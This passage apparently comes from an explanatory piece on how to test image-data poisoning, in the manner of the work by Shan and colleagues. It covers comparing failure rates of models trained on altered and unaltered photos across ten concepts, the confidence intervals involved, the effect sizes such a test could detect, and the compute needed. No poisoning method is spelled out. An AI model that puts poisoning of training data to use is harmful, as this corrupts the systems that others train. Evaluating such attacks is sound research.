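The main result would be the difference in failure rate between the model trained on altered photos and the one trained on unaltered photos, calculated separately for each of the ten concepts. The confidence interval should use ten as the sample size. If the differences varied as much as the success rates in the example above, the margin of error would be about 13 points. An effect of 70 or 80 points, as Shan and colleagues report for 50 images, would be clear, but the experiment could miss an effect of 5 or 10. To learn how much of the variation is due to the concept and how much to chance, the experimenters would also have to repeat all four runs several times for at least one concept.

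Without those repeats, the experiment takes 40 training runs. For a model like the one Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, those runs would take 320 days on one GPU, or about a month on ten. Training a finished model further on a small batch should take much less time.
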